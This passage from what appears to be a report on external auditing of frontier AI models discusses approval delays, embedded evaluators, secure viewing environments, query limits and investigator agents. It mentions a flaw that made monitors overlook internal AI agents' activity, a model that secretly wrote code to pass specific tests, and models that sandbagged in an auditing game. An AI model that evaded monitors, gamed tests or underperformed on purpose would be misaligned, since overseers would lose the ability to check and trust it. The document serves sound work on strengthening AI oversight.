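| Reviewers on call | *r* | 5 days to 2 hours | 70 | Hurried checks, and reviewers who learn what the auditors suspect |
| Investigator agents inside the boundary | *w* and *c* | 2 hours to 15 minutes, 20 reviews to 1 | 66 | Agents miss evidence or follow false leads |
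| Free exploration inside, then a fixed test | *c* | 20 reviews to 1, with 2 extra days for the test | 72 | A real effect fails the test |

None of these changes alone meets a 20-day deadline. Standing approval leaves 100 days of review, and each of the others leaves 60 days of approval. Combining standing approval with viewing results inside brings the total down to 10 days.

Standing approval is becoming more realistic. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that embedding evaluators would speed up investigations after an incident, because the legal agreements would already be in place and the evaluators would know the company's systems. They also expect that unexpected findings would be easier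 to follow up.

Familiarity with a company's systems can help auditors find flaws. During a three-week security test at Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting made the company's software misclassify the activity of internal AI agents, so monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

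Someone who works in a company's offices may also overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the audit. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, seating them away from unrelated work, logging what they do and screening material before it leaves, as secure data centres do. A waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor would also help. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have examined. With strict enough limits, an evaluator might in some respects be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

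Kalkar and colleagues are more worried about independence. They report that tensions over publishing findings have already arisen, along with doubts about whether evaluators will get enough information and time. They fear that evaluation on the developers' terms will come to seem normal.

A public body could do the vetting instead. A California law passed in September 2026 lets organisations earn an official designation by demonstrating their expertise, independence and methods. The law doesn't require developers to use these organisations, so a designated auditor would still need a developer's consent. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require large developers to be assessed by a licensed organisation every six months. Six months is about 130 working days, so an audit that took 165 would still be running when the next one was due.

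Gomez and colleagues, who write mainly about a company's own auditors, recommend viewing results inside the environment through a remote desktop with the clipboard, external drives and screen capture turned off. Only technical specialists would enter this environment, while general auditors would read policies and records on ordinary systems. Auditors will still remember what they read, so this arrangement relies on vetting and confidentiality agreements.

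Gomez and colleagues also suggest limiting how many queries an auditor can send. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked under such a limit when it examined the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. A limit makes it harder to extract confidential information about a model in bulk, but it can also delay each step of an audit, as a queue would. If it added four hours to every step, the 10-day interactive audit would take 20 days.

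Automatic release suits results that are single scores. A score between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, can take 101 values, so it carries less than 7 bits of information. Fifteen such scores carry about 100 bits at most, roughly as much as a dozen characters of text. This is far too little to leak a model's weights, but enough to reveal how many layers it has. The facility would therefore need to cap the total number of scores as well as set a rule for each one. Brundage and colleagues describe a related trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used sealed graphics chips for an evaluation that protected both sides' secrets. The trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

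Checking a table usually takes minutes, so reviewers on call could probably clear most tables within two hours, but probably not a trained probe. A developer that has signed the EU Code would need the auditor's permission to have its own staff check every result, because signatories agree not to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluators' express permission. When the developer asks, the auditor could request independent reviewers instead.

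An investigator agent inside the boundary can run a long chain of experiments quickly, but it may also reach the wrong finding quickly. In *AuditBench*, the agent's average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind of model to 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that secretly wrote code to pass specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

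Agents can also rely too much on what they are given. Agents that read summaries of earlier test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without the summaries. A person inside the boundary should therefore check what the agent tried before anyone releases its conclusion.

The tools also need work beforehand. Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw readings of a model's internals were too long and noisy for the agent, so they built several stages of filtering by trial and error. Auditors can do this preparation and rehearse the whole audit on an open model while they wait for approval.

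A developer may refuse some of these arrangements. Goyal and colleagues suggest negotiating for more data or computing power when a developer won't give deeper access. This could work for an audit that measures a gap between two groups, where extra queries helped more than access to internals. It would work badly for another of their tasks, detecting whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to internals was decisive there, and the layers closest to the input helped most.

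### Exploring first and testing afterwards

The auditors set some transcripts aside to guard against lucky findings, which also divides the audit into two stages that suit different kinds of access. They first explore in an interactive session, without releasing anything, while the custodian keeps the reserved transcripts locked. The auditors then write down their test and the result that would count against their hypothesis, and the custodian unlocks the transcripts for a single batch run.

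In the Russian case, the hypothesis might be that descriptions of the activations mention the reply's language before the reply begins. The auditors would count how often this happened in locked transcripts with foreign-language replies and compare that with the count for locked transcripts with English replies. They would release only the counts and the written plan.

If exploration takes 5 days, the plan and the test a day each, and the review 5 days, the audit takes 12 days. If exploration has to go through the four-hour queue, the audit takes 22 days. The auditors could bring that back under 20 by timing their jobs so that every second one waits overnight.

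The 12-day version leaves 8 days for a second attempt if the hypothesis fails. But if each attempt has a 5% chance of a false pass, two independent attempts have an almost 10% chance of producing at least one. The auditors can lower this to about 5% by setting a limit of 2.5% for each attempt. They should also ask the custodian to lock away two sets of transcripts at the start, one for each attempt. Smaller sets and a stricter limit both make the test more likely to miss a real effect.

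Taylor and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own game. After they learned which models were sandbagging, they tried more methods, and some looked promising. They warn that this is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won with those methods, because the auditors would have had to choose them without knowing the answers.

The fixed test covers only the claim the auditors wrote down. Exploration may also turn up something alarming that happened once and nobody can reproduce before the deadline. The auditors should still report it, labelled as an exploratory finding.

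### Signs that delay is distorting an audit

Delay can change what auditors do before it makes them miss a deadline, and some of these changes leave traces in the records.

Requests for release may grow. One large request is little evidence of a problem, since a few at OpenSAFELY contained more than 30 files and the Bennett Institute accepts that there can be good reasons for this. A continuing rise in the number of experiments behind each request is more worrying if the auditors still can't see results until they are released. They may be guessing which experiments they will need several steps ahead because they don't have time to wait for earlier results.

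Abandoned follow-ups are a stronger sign, but they are visible only if the auditors record the ideas they drop. In the sandbagging game, the auditors estimated a 95% chance that the harmless model they never trained was sandbagging, both after the first phase and after the second. A reader who saw only the two figures might think the second phase had confirmed the first.

The auditors' confidence doesn't show that they had enough time. After the first phase, they wrote that they were confident only one of the five models should be deployed, but that model was a sandbagger.

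Rushed evaluators also tend to rely on existing tests. In their paper on outside access, Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun tests that failed. A report that contains only standard benchmarks, each run once, may reflect the schedule more than the auditors' judgement of which tests were needed.

A lack of amendments can also be a bad sign. If an open-ended investigation never needs a change of scope, the approval may have been well drafted, or the auditors may have ignored every result that pointed outside the approved scope. If they release only tables of scores, they may have avoided experiments whose results would take longer to clear. A quick way to find out is to ask them which experiments they would have run if results were cleared instantly, although people don't always notice how a delay has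 affected them.

When these signs appear, the auditors can ask for more time or a quicker arrangement. If they get neither, their report should list the experiments they dropped and say which conclusions each one could have changed.
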